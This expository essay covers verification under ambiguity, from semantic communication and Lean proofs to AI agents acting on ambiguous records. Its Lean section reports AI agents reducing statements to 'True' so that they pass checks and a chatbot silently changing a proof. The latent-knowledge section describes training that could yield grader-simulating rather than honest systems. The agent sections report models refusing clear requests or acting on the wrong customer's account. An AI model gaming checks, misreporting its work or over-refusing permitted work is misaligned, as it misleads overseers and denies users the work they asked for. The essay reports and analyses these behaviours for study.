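Bob still needs the precaution even if Alice wants to help, because he can't rely on her knowledge unless he can tell when he has misunderstood it. Juba and Sudan proved this for the case where Alice might be speaking any language that a computer can quickly translate into hers and back. Whatever method Bob uses, some Alice who speaks one of these languages would help a person who knew it but mislead Bob.

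The search can also be hopelessly slow. Imagine an Alice who ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular password of *k* bits. She is helpful, because anyone who knows the password can talk to her. But Bob may have to try up to 2ᵏ passwords, which is about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. All the wrong ones get the same silence, so he can't tell when he is close, much as solvers of Kryptos learn nothing from a rejected answer. Bob's time therefore has to grow exponentially with the length of the shortest program that can talk to Alice, unless he could have solved the problem quickly without her. (The proof assumes that PSPACE contains problems with no fast randomised solution, which most computer scientists believe.)

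Juba and Sudan suggest that narrowing the range of possible languages might speed up the search. Goldwasser and colleagues needed a similar restriction on translators of whale communication. People learning a foreign language presumably benefit from such a restriction too, since they can assume that its speakers eat, sleep and name things.

If Alice knows no more than Bob, she can give him a puzzle that is easy to set but hard to solve. For instance, she could send him the product of two large primes and later send the primes. Bob can't easily factor the product, but he can multiply the primes and check that the result matches. If he had asked for exactly this, he would have good evidence that she understood that part of the request.

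### Sensing

In *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2008), Juba and Sudan extended the theory from hard computational problems to more common goals of conversation, such as printing a document or buying a book. They showed that, under some technical conditions, Bob can achieve a goal with any helpful partner if and only if he can verify some related goal that is sufficient for it.

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) made this more general in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. They describe a *user* with a goal and a *server* that might help. An imaginary referee watches everything and decides whether the user is achieving the goal. The user has *sensing* if it can reproduce the referee's verdict well enough from what it can see. For example, a computer trying to print a document has sensing if it can inspect the printed page, but not if it receives only an "OK" that the printer sends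 even after printing nonsense.

Goldreich and colleagues proved that sensing is sufficient. A user who can sense progress with every server can achieve the goal with any server that could have helped some other user. In their method, which they call "try and check", the user acts on one interpretation until sensing shows that it isn't working, then tries another. They offer this as a proof of what is possible and don't recommend building it, since trying every interpretation can take far too long.

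Sensing is also necessary when the task has to end. A user who must print one page and then stop needs a stopping rule, and if that rule is right with every helpful server, it already shows when the goal has been achieved. Sensing isn't always necessary if the conversation continues forever. For example, if the goal is only to print infinitely many good pages, and bad ones in between don't matter, a computer can achieve it by repeatedly cycling through all the formats without looking at a page. Learning theorists make a similar distinction between finite identification and identification in the limit.

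### Changing something to see what happens

If Bob can see Alice, he can ask her to turn left and watch which way she turns. This would immediately reveal that the words were swapped, which talking about "left" and "right" had not done. By acting, Bob creates evidence that depends on which interpretation is true.

Scientists use the same approach to find out which of two things causes the other. Suppose that half the people in a town drink coffee every evening and half are poor sleepers. Among the coffee drinkers, 80% sleep badly, compared with 20% of everyone else. Perhaps the coffee keeps people awake, or perhaps poor sleepers are tired and drink coffee to get through the evening. The first reading multiplies the probability of drinking coffee by the probability of sleeping badly given coffee, and the second multiplies the same two things in the other order:

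P(coffee) × P(bad sleep | coffee) = P(bad sleep) × P(coffee | bad sleep)

Both sides equal 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other combinations match too. Each person surveyed therefore contributes a likelihood ratio of 1, so surveying a million more people wouldn't change the odds.

Suppose a researcher chooses people at random and gives them coffee every evening. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of an *intervention*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention replaces the rule that sets one variable and leaves the rules for all the others unchanged. Here the researcher's choice replaces whatever used to make people drink coffee.

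| | Coffee causes bad sleep | Bad sleep causes coffee drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sleep among people who choose coffee | 80% | 80% |
| Bad sleep among people who choose no coffee | 20% | 20% |
| Bad sleep among people given coffee at random | 80% | 50% |

If the researcher gives coffee to 100 people and 80 of them sleep badly, the result is over 200 million times as probable under the first reading as under the second.

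Whether an intervention is enough depends on which interpretations still fit the evidence. A stressful job might cause both the coffee drinking and the bad sleep. In that case, half the people given coffee would sleep badly, just as they would if bad sleep caused the coffee drinking. To separate these two interpretations, the researcher would have to improve people's sleep and see whether they drank less coffee. The coffee intervention also has to change only the coffee. If the researcher tells people that coffee will keep them awake, the warning alone might keep them awake.

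### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians now have a check at least as strict as Bob's. They write a statement and its proof in a computer-readable language such as Lean, and a program checks whether every step follows the rules. This is probably the strongest verification signal in use for difficult claims, because it doesn't depend on trusting or understanding whoever wrote the proof.

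In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with the AI model Claude. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines and that six checkers accepted it, although nobody can yet explain why the argument works. The proof assistant Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so it helps to use several checkers. They are most useful if they don't share the same faults.

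The checker certifies the formal statement, but someone still has to establish that this statement means the same as the claim people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. The theorem can be carelessly written in Lean as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

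Lean would expose that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement, but not a mistake that made the theorem too easy. Suppose someone added the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are all odd. The statement would then be trivially true, because two odd numbers add up to an even one, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and finds that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper. So the fact that the code compiles doesn't show that a computer has checked the main result. These cases are not failures of Lean, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

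Other audits have found similar gaps:

- *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translates whole papers into Lean. Experts compared 494 of its statements, from 20 papers, with the originals and judged 473 of them faithful. The other 21 were all in files that Lean accepted, with no missing proofs.
- *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the paper requires a two-dimensional object and the Lean version leaves out the dimension. OpenAI's own notes acknowledge this.
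- *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports on AI agents that translated a large verified program into Lean. An audit found that they had reduced 1,091 statements to the word "True", which is very easy to prove. The project's overall test had also skipped all the translated files. The team then repaired both problems.

If an AI system only has to produce a file that compiles, it can succeed without formalising anything. In the first run described in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), all five files passed even though they were empty. Later versions passed with a definition that was just "True", or with only one direction of an if-and-only-if theorem. These errors don't show how common unfaithful statements are in general, which *Beyond Correctness* leaves open.

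### The written argument and the formal one

Even when the formal statement is faithful, the accompanying written proof can be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a wrong proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and produced a valid proof.

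Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean version. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They say people still have to check the written argument because Lean certifies the theorem by a different route, but they don't say that the paper is wrong.

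Resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, provably harder than deciding whether a program will halt. This rules out a method that translates every possible text faithfully, but it doesn't stop an expert from checking a particular statement. Xena says such checking is usually easy for someone who knows Lean, although stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of the standard library.

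Mathematicians can make checking easier by limiting how much needs human judgement. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts the main statements and all their special definitions into one file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project. Another tool then confirms that the project proves exactly those statements. The Riemann hypothesis has a similar advantage because the standard library contained a reviewed definition of it before anyone had a proof. According to *ProofVMM* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's requirements for a valid headline proof include a match with a trusted statement, code that compiles cleanly and an independent check.

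Software can help with the comparison, but far less reliably than Lean checks a proof. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge whether items in a paper had a matching statement in Lean, and an ordinary program to check whether the proofs were complete. The combined system classified about 92% of 98 items correctly, which makes it useful for finding gaps.

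A proof can also provide some evidence that its statement was formalized correctly. Axiom Math's Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked them all. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, for example, the classification would have been false and unprovable. But the proof could still work if a mistake in the definitions made the statement weaker.

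The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole approach in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They call OpenAI's release industrial pollution and argue that a theorem should be believed only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof. They are right that a checker doesn't give anyone understanding, but a false statement is very unlikely to get past several independent checkers, even if nobody understands the proof. Their case for human readers is strongest for the theorem's statement, because no checker can compare it with what a mathematician meant.

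### Rewarding an AI system for correct answers

Feedback from people is a much weaker signal than a formal proof, even when it is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. They prove that correct feedback can't guarantee honest answers.

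In one of their examples, developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. Suppose the engineer is right about all 1,000 pieces used in training. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An honest system reports whether it believes the code is correct. It gets 1,000 marks out of 1,000.
2. An *evaluation simulator* instead predicts what the engineer will believe. The engineer is always right here, so it gives the same answers and also gets 1,000.
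3. A training method that depends only on the system's behaviour and its marks therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other.
4. After training, someone submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system reports that the code is wrong, while the simulator reports that it is right.

The theorem assumes that the engineer would make a mistake somewhere outside the training examples, and that training may produce any system that does as well as possible on them. The second assumption is more debatable, because real training methods probably favour some systems over others. The theorem therefore shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. A built-in bias towards some systems works like a prior, and developers would need some reason to think that it favours honesty.

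Adding the difficult code to the training set is not enough if the engineer marks it wrongly in a predictable way, because a system then gets the best score by repeating the engineer's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, every system with the best possible score is a simulator. Random mistakes do less harm, because the truth may still be the best prediction of the mark.

An honest answer can also be false. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen will sometimes honestly make a wrong call if the linesmen are right only 99% of the time. Friedl and colleagues show that, in almost all the environments they consider, honest and true answers coincide if the system observes enough to determine the answer and is capable enough to model the world accurately. Under these conditions, the answers the engineer would rate as true match the honest ones wherever the engineer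 is right, so they match everywhere only if the engineer is always right.

These results assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. They therefore do not cover misunderstandings such as swapping "left" and "right", which could make honest answers misleading even with perfect feedback.

Better instruments can let developers check more answers directly. Johann Galle, for example, confirmed astronomers' inference about Neptune by seeing the planet through a telescope. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about. They also suggest using evidence from inside the system, which their theorem doesn't rule out. Developers would have to show that this evidence reflects what the system believes rather than what it expects the engineer to believe.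 The consistency probes that learned to predict a planted expert's opinion would have failed that test.

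## Acting when the readings cannot be told apart

The eavesdropper can't certify either reading of WNAJW, but may still have to decide whether to look for the pilot at a river or at an arena. Ancient critics of scepticism thought that people without beliefs couldn't make such decisions, an objection scholars call the *inactivity charge*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* notes that even eating, or leaving a room without walking into a wall, seems to involve believing something.

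The Stoics held that people act only after assenting to an impression. In a report discussed in Machuca's *Ancient Skepticism* (2011), Plutarch says that Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BCE, replied that sensation and impulse are enough. Plutarch adds that someone who suspends judgement still walks to the bath rather than the mountain, because only the bath looks like a bath to them.

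In daily life, Sextus followed appearances, which included hunger, the customs he grew up with and the skills he had learned. This is a reasonable account of everyday decisions such as when to eat, but it gives no guidance when things appear equally in two ways. For example, neither hunger nor custom gives a reason to choose RIVER over ARENA.

Carneades, a later head of the Academy, said that people can act on a persuasive impression while admitting that it may be false. In an example Sextus reports, a man sees a coil on the floor of a dark room and jumps over it in case it is a snake. It doesn't move, so perhaps it is a rope, but snakes also lie still in cold weather, so he prods it with a stick. A man running from enemies has no time to check and must go by his first impression. Carneades compared this difference in how much people check to the way they question one witness about a small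 matter and several about a large one.

### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, applied a similar thought to science. He argued that we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question. Philosophers now call this the problem of *inductive risk*. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

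The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He also argued that no single standard of acceptance would work, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. The probability that a vaccine is safe might be high enough to give it to animals but too low to give it to children.

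Rudner anticipated part of this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that being 90% confident of something is not the same as accepting a further claim about probabilities. That seems right about private opinions, but publishing a number is an action and can do harm. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. An adviser choosing between "likely" and "very likely", for example, must decide which way to round. Wavell objects that Rudner's examples come from medicine and industry, and don't show that values matter when the only aim is knowledge.

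Jeffrey's distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the threshold for acting on it is useful for an agent that has to act. The probability depends on the evidence and the prior, while the threshold depends on what the agent could gain or lose.

### Acting on what every reading shares

Sometimes an agent doesn't need a threshold, because the conclusion it needs is true under every admissible reading. If the pilot's word must be either RIVER or ARENA, the eavesdropper can certify that it contains an R without knowing which word it was, because both words do.

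Database researchers call this kind of conclusion a *certain answer*, one that holds in every database compatible with what is known. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, applies the idea to AI agents. In his example, an agent asks which accounts someone could reach from a particular account during March. The system returns a first page of 100 accounts and reports that there are 343 in total. What the agent can certify depends on what the other 243 might be:

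- "There are 343 accounts" is certain, and "there are 100" is false.
- "None of the accounts is in Ohio" is not certain, even if none on the first page is.
- If 12 accounts on the first page meet some further condition, the total that meet it is certainly between 12 and 255.

These are certainties about the database, which may be wrong. Zhang also points out that nothing inside the system can establish what the user meant by "during March". A system could avoid every unsupported claim by never answering, so he proposes measuring both how often it answers and how often its answers lack support.

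The same method can help with an ambiguous instruction. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to "delete the old reports", which may mean the reports that are more than five years old or those that a newer version has replaced. If 25 reports fit both descriptions, the agent can delete them whichever meaning the user intended, and the ambiguity affects only the rest.

*Selective classification* extends this to rules that a learner infers from examples. Suppose "old" means older than some cut-off age, and the user has called a seven-year-old report old and a three-year-old report not old. Every cut-off that fits these examples makes a nine-year-old report old and a one-year-old report not old. Only some of them make a five-year-old report old, so the agent abstains on that report.

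In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved that a strategy that answers only when all the surviving rules agree never makes a mistake, provided the true rule is among the candidates, and that no other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more often. If a strategy answers a case on which two surviving rules disagree, at least one of them contradicts the answer and might be the true rule.

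The price is abstention. With *n* candidate rules and *m* random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strategy abstains on at most this share of new cases:

(*n* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ *m*

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1% for 10 rules and about 70% for 1,000 rules. A learner that always answers, using any rule that fits the examples, needs far less data. Its formula has ln *n* in place of *n* ln 2, so with 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples its error rate is at most about 1%. Requiring certainty can therefore turn a 1% error rate into abstention on most cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no formula can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor for every set of rules.

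With infinitely many candidate rules, the agent may have to abstain on everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe two classes of points that lie on two arcs bulging towards each other, with a straight line between them as the true boundary. However many points the learner has seen, some line that fits them all separates the next point from its neighbours, so the rules that fit almost never agree about a new point. This is a worst case, and they prove that coverage is much better for some common distributions. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that some candidate is perfect. A learner that is allowed to abstain can then match the best candidate on the cases it answers, but that candidate may make mistakes.

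### Finding out after admitting ignorance

Abstaining is more useful if the agent then learns the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that must either answer correctly or say "I don't know" and then see the right answer. An opponent may choose the questions, so the learner can't count on getting typical ones.

One example is a bar with 10 regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight but doesn't know who either person is. There are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The owner makes a prediction only when all the remaining pairs give the same answer, and otherwise says "I don't know" and watches what happens. Because the pairs' predictions differed, the outcome rules out at least one of them, so the owner says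 "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorising the result for every possible group could take 1,024 evenings.

Admitting ignorance also encourages an agent to explore. In another example, an agent travels repeatedly across a network without knowing what some of the roads cost. It tries the middle route, which costs 13. If it makes plausible guesses about the unknown costs, it may conclude that this route is the cheapest and use it forever. If it instead recognizes that it can't work out the cost of one road on the top route, it has a reason to try that route, and discovers that it costs only 12.

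A learner that must never make a mistake may have to withhold its answer many times. Suppose exactly one of a million account numbers is fraudulent, and the learner must say whether each number it sees is the fraudulent one. To avoid any error, it may have to say "I don't know" 999,999 times. If it is allowed one error, it can answer "no" until it is wrong, and that error identifies the fraudulent number.

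Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that allowing a single mistake helps with any finite list of hypotheses, not just this one. In a simple version of their method, a learner with a million hypotheses says "I don't know" if at least 1,000 of the remaining hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each "I don't know" before the mistake eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner says it at most 1,000 times. After the mistake, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses are left, and the learner can finish without another error by saying "I don't know" fewer than 1,000 more times. A refined version needs only about 1,414 "I don't know" answers in total, or 60 if five mistakes are allowed.

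### Two sets of reports

How much caution is worthwhile depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose that sets A and B don't overlap, and that the agent can delete A, delete B, ask the user which to delete, or move both to an archive from which the user can recover them. Deleting the right set is worth 10 and deleting the wrong one −100. Asking first is worth 8, because it leads to the right deletion but takes some of the user's time. Archiving both sets is worth 6.

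*Regret* is the value the best action would have achieved minus the value of the action taken. Deleting A when the user meant B has a regret of 10 − (−100) = 110. The table gives expected values for an agent that thinks the user is equally likely to have meant A or B.

| Action | If the user meant A | If the user meant B | Expected value at 50% | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
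| Delete A | 10 | −100 | −45 | −100 | 110 |
| Delete B | −100 | 10 | −45 | −100 | 110 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Archive both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Asking the user what they meant is best by all three standards. The objection that suspending judgement leads to inactivity fails here too, because the agent can do something useful without deciding what the user meant.

If the agent thinks A has probability *p*, deleting A has an expected value of 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100. This is more than the 8 from asking only if *p* is above 108/110, or about 98.2%. An agent that is 95% sure should ask, even though deleting A would usually be right. The worst-case and greatest-regret rules don't use *p*, so an agent following either would ask even at 99.9%, when deleting A is worth 9.89 on average.

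The threshold depends on what else the agent can do:

| Best alternative | Its value | Delete A only if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 8 | 98.2% |
| Archive both | 6 | 96.4% |
| Leave everything alone | 0 | 90.9% |

The evidence about the user's meaning is the same in every row. This supports Jeffrey's point that no single probability is high enough for every purpose.

Asking is worth 8 only if the answer is reliable. If the user misremembers which set is which with probability *e*, asking is worth 8 − 110*e*, because a wrong answer results in −102 instead of 8. The archive is better if *e* is more than 2/110, or about 1.8%.

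### When nobody can answer or the odds are unknown

If the user is away, the agent should archive both sets unless it is more than 96.4% sure of one of them. Archiving lets it wait until someone can say which set the user meant. If there is no archive either, the agent has to choose between deleting one set and leaving everything alone, and exactly how sure it is matters much more.

The agent may not have an exact probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think black is less probable than red, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. People seem to dislike bets whose odds they don't know, a tendency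 economists call *ambiguity aversion*.

Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, replied that a coin can remove the ambiguity. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow has exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, the same as betting on red, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. An agent could likewise toss a coin to choose between the two sets of reports. It would then know its odds exactly, but the expected value would still be −45.

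Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for ambiguity-averse agents in 1989. The agent finds the lowest expected value each action could have under any probability it considers reasonable, then picks the action for which this is highest. Suppose the agent can say only that A has a probability between 90% and 99%. Deleting A then has an expected value between −1 and 8.9. If the only alternative is to leave everything alone, which has a value of 0, an agent following the rule would do that, because 0 is more than −1. An agent that used the middle of the range, 94.5%, would value deletion at 3.95 and go ahead.

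Critics object that this rule gives too much weight to the least favourable odds and can lead an agent to turn down free information. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, the rule amounts to choosing by the worst case. But if the user can answer a question, both agents will ask, because neither 90% nor 94.5% reaches the 98.2% threshold. The dispute about unknown odds matters most when no action works reasonably well on every reading.

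### What AI agents do

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for AI agents that act on people's records. It comes from linguists' work on *presupposition*, which is what a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. The agent may cancel it if one of three things is true of that presupposition:

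- The agent has seen that it holds, for example because a complete search found only one reservation.
- The agent has raised the question, and the user has said which reservation to cancel or has told it to go ahead anyway.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone.

Zhao and colleagues gave agents 16 tasks of this kind, each with an irreversible action, and varied what the search showed. In October 2026, they tested 36 earlier models and three newer ones. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

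| What the search showed | Earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier models often ignored a record that they could count but not see, though most could report the count correctly in a separate test. Opening the record made a large difference to whether a model acted. With low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. With high effort, it opened the record in 95% of runs and acted in 3%. Llama 4 Maverick, however, acted in 98% of runs even when it could see both records.

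The user's claims also affected how the earlier models acted. One test used models that reliably acted on a true claim that a folder was empty. When the user asked them to delete a folder because it was empty, but its record showed one item, they went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% without the false claim. They seem to have treated the claim as something to check. But when two records matched a request, adding "there is only one" raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among models that reliably acted on a single record.

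No model can be more careful with two records than with one if everything it can look up is the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues prove this much as one proves that no procedure can certify RIVER. Caution therefore also keeps a model from acting when there is only one record. For example, the three newer models rarely acted when they saw the note about possible other matches, but they were just as reluctant when there was only one record, acting in 4%, 13% and 6% of runs.

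In a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the shop's search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Listing both customers reduced the errors, but agents then often revealed one customer's details to the other. The best solution was a search that returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. When users knew their address and told the truth, this prevented both kinds of harm, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode.

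Being able to undo an action helped less than one might expect, because users are unlikely to undo a mistake they don't know about. Zhao and colleagues repeated some tests with 13 earlier models and an action that could be reversed. Some models acted more often. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

### Certifying the action instead of the reading

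An agent can sometimes show that an action is safe without finding out which reading is true. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, build a method on this idea for agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. In one of their examples, an agent remembers that a folder holds temporary files, but someone may since have started using it for shared results. The method works as follows:

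1. List the possible situations that could make a difference to safety.
2. Score each one by how badly it fits the evidence, and discard those with a score above some limit. Past cases with known answers set the limit, so that the true situation survives at least, say, 95% of the time.
3. Act only if the action is safe in every situation that is left.
4. Otherwise, run a cheap and harmless check, such as finding out who owns the folder. Choose the one expected to do most to rule out the situations that make the action unsafe.
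5. If no check is worth its cost, wait, ask someone with authority or decline.

The agent can act unsafely only if the method has ruled out the true situation. If that happens in at most 5% of cases, the agent acts unsafely in at most 5% of cases. This guarantee requires the list in step 1 to be complete. If the list omits the true situation with probability β, the limit rises to 5% + β.

Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with three to six possible situations per case and checks that always gave the right result.

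| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible situation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.55 |

Refusing to act made the agent safe but not very useful. Making about one check for every two tasks recovered nearly all the work lost by refusing. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true situation off the list of possibilities in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. These figures show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well a real agent would list the possibilities, which is probably the hardest part.

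The 5% limit applies to all cases, including those where the agent does nothing. Without checks, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2% of cases, so about 5.3% of the actions it took were unsafe. The limit also has to suit the stakes. With the values from the report-deletion example, an agent that is right 97.4% of the time and wrong 2.6% of the time earns about 7.1 per task before any deduction for checks, which is less than the 8 it would earn by always asking. When Akewar and Ranjan set the limit at 1%, unsafe actions fell to 0.6%, and an agent with that error rate would earn about 9.3.

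### The case against asking too often

Asking every time has drawbacks, and some agents already ask when nothing is unclear. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of clear instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23% and Kimi K2.5 on 44%. When they added an instruction to ask if more than one record fitted, 7 of the 36 earlier models still acted on clear requests but acted much less often when the search counted two records. Another 16 acted on at most a quarter of the clear requests. People who get too many questions may also start approving everything without reading it.

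A question is useful only if its answer can distinguish between the readings. In the simulated shop, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising doubt about which account was right. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not have identified the customer, and none followed an answer that did. "Are you sure?" is a poor question because a user who meant A and a user who meant B will both say yes.

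In the deletion example, a question costs 2 and a mistake costs 110, so avoiding one mistake is worth up to 55 questions. An agent that learns a user's habits by asking, and starts with 50 hypotheses about them, needs at most 49 questions to avoid all mistakes, at a cost of 98. Allowing one mistake would reduce the questions to about 10, but the total cost could be 130. With 1,000 hypotheses, avoiding all mistakes could cost 1,998, while allowing one would cost at most about 200. An agent with many possibilities to eliminate should therefore accept some risk of error, if 110 covers the full harm of a mistake.

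By contrast, the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second record is. Suppose one request in a thousand has two matching records, and the search shows only one of them, which is the wrong one half the time. With the same values as before, an agent that always acts earns an average of 9,945 per thousand requests, and one that always asks, as the standard requires here, earns 8,000. If the search also reports how many records match, the agent can meet the standard by asking only about the ambiguous request and acting on the other 999, which earns 9,998.

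If the search can't report a count, the strict rule is easier to defend when somebody else would bear the loss. A user may reasonably accept a small risk to their own reports to avoid being interrupted. But the other Sophia Silva gains nothing from the saved time, and nobody has asked whether she accepts the risk to her flight.
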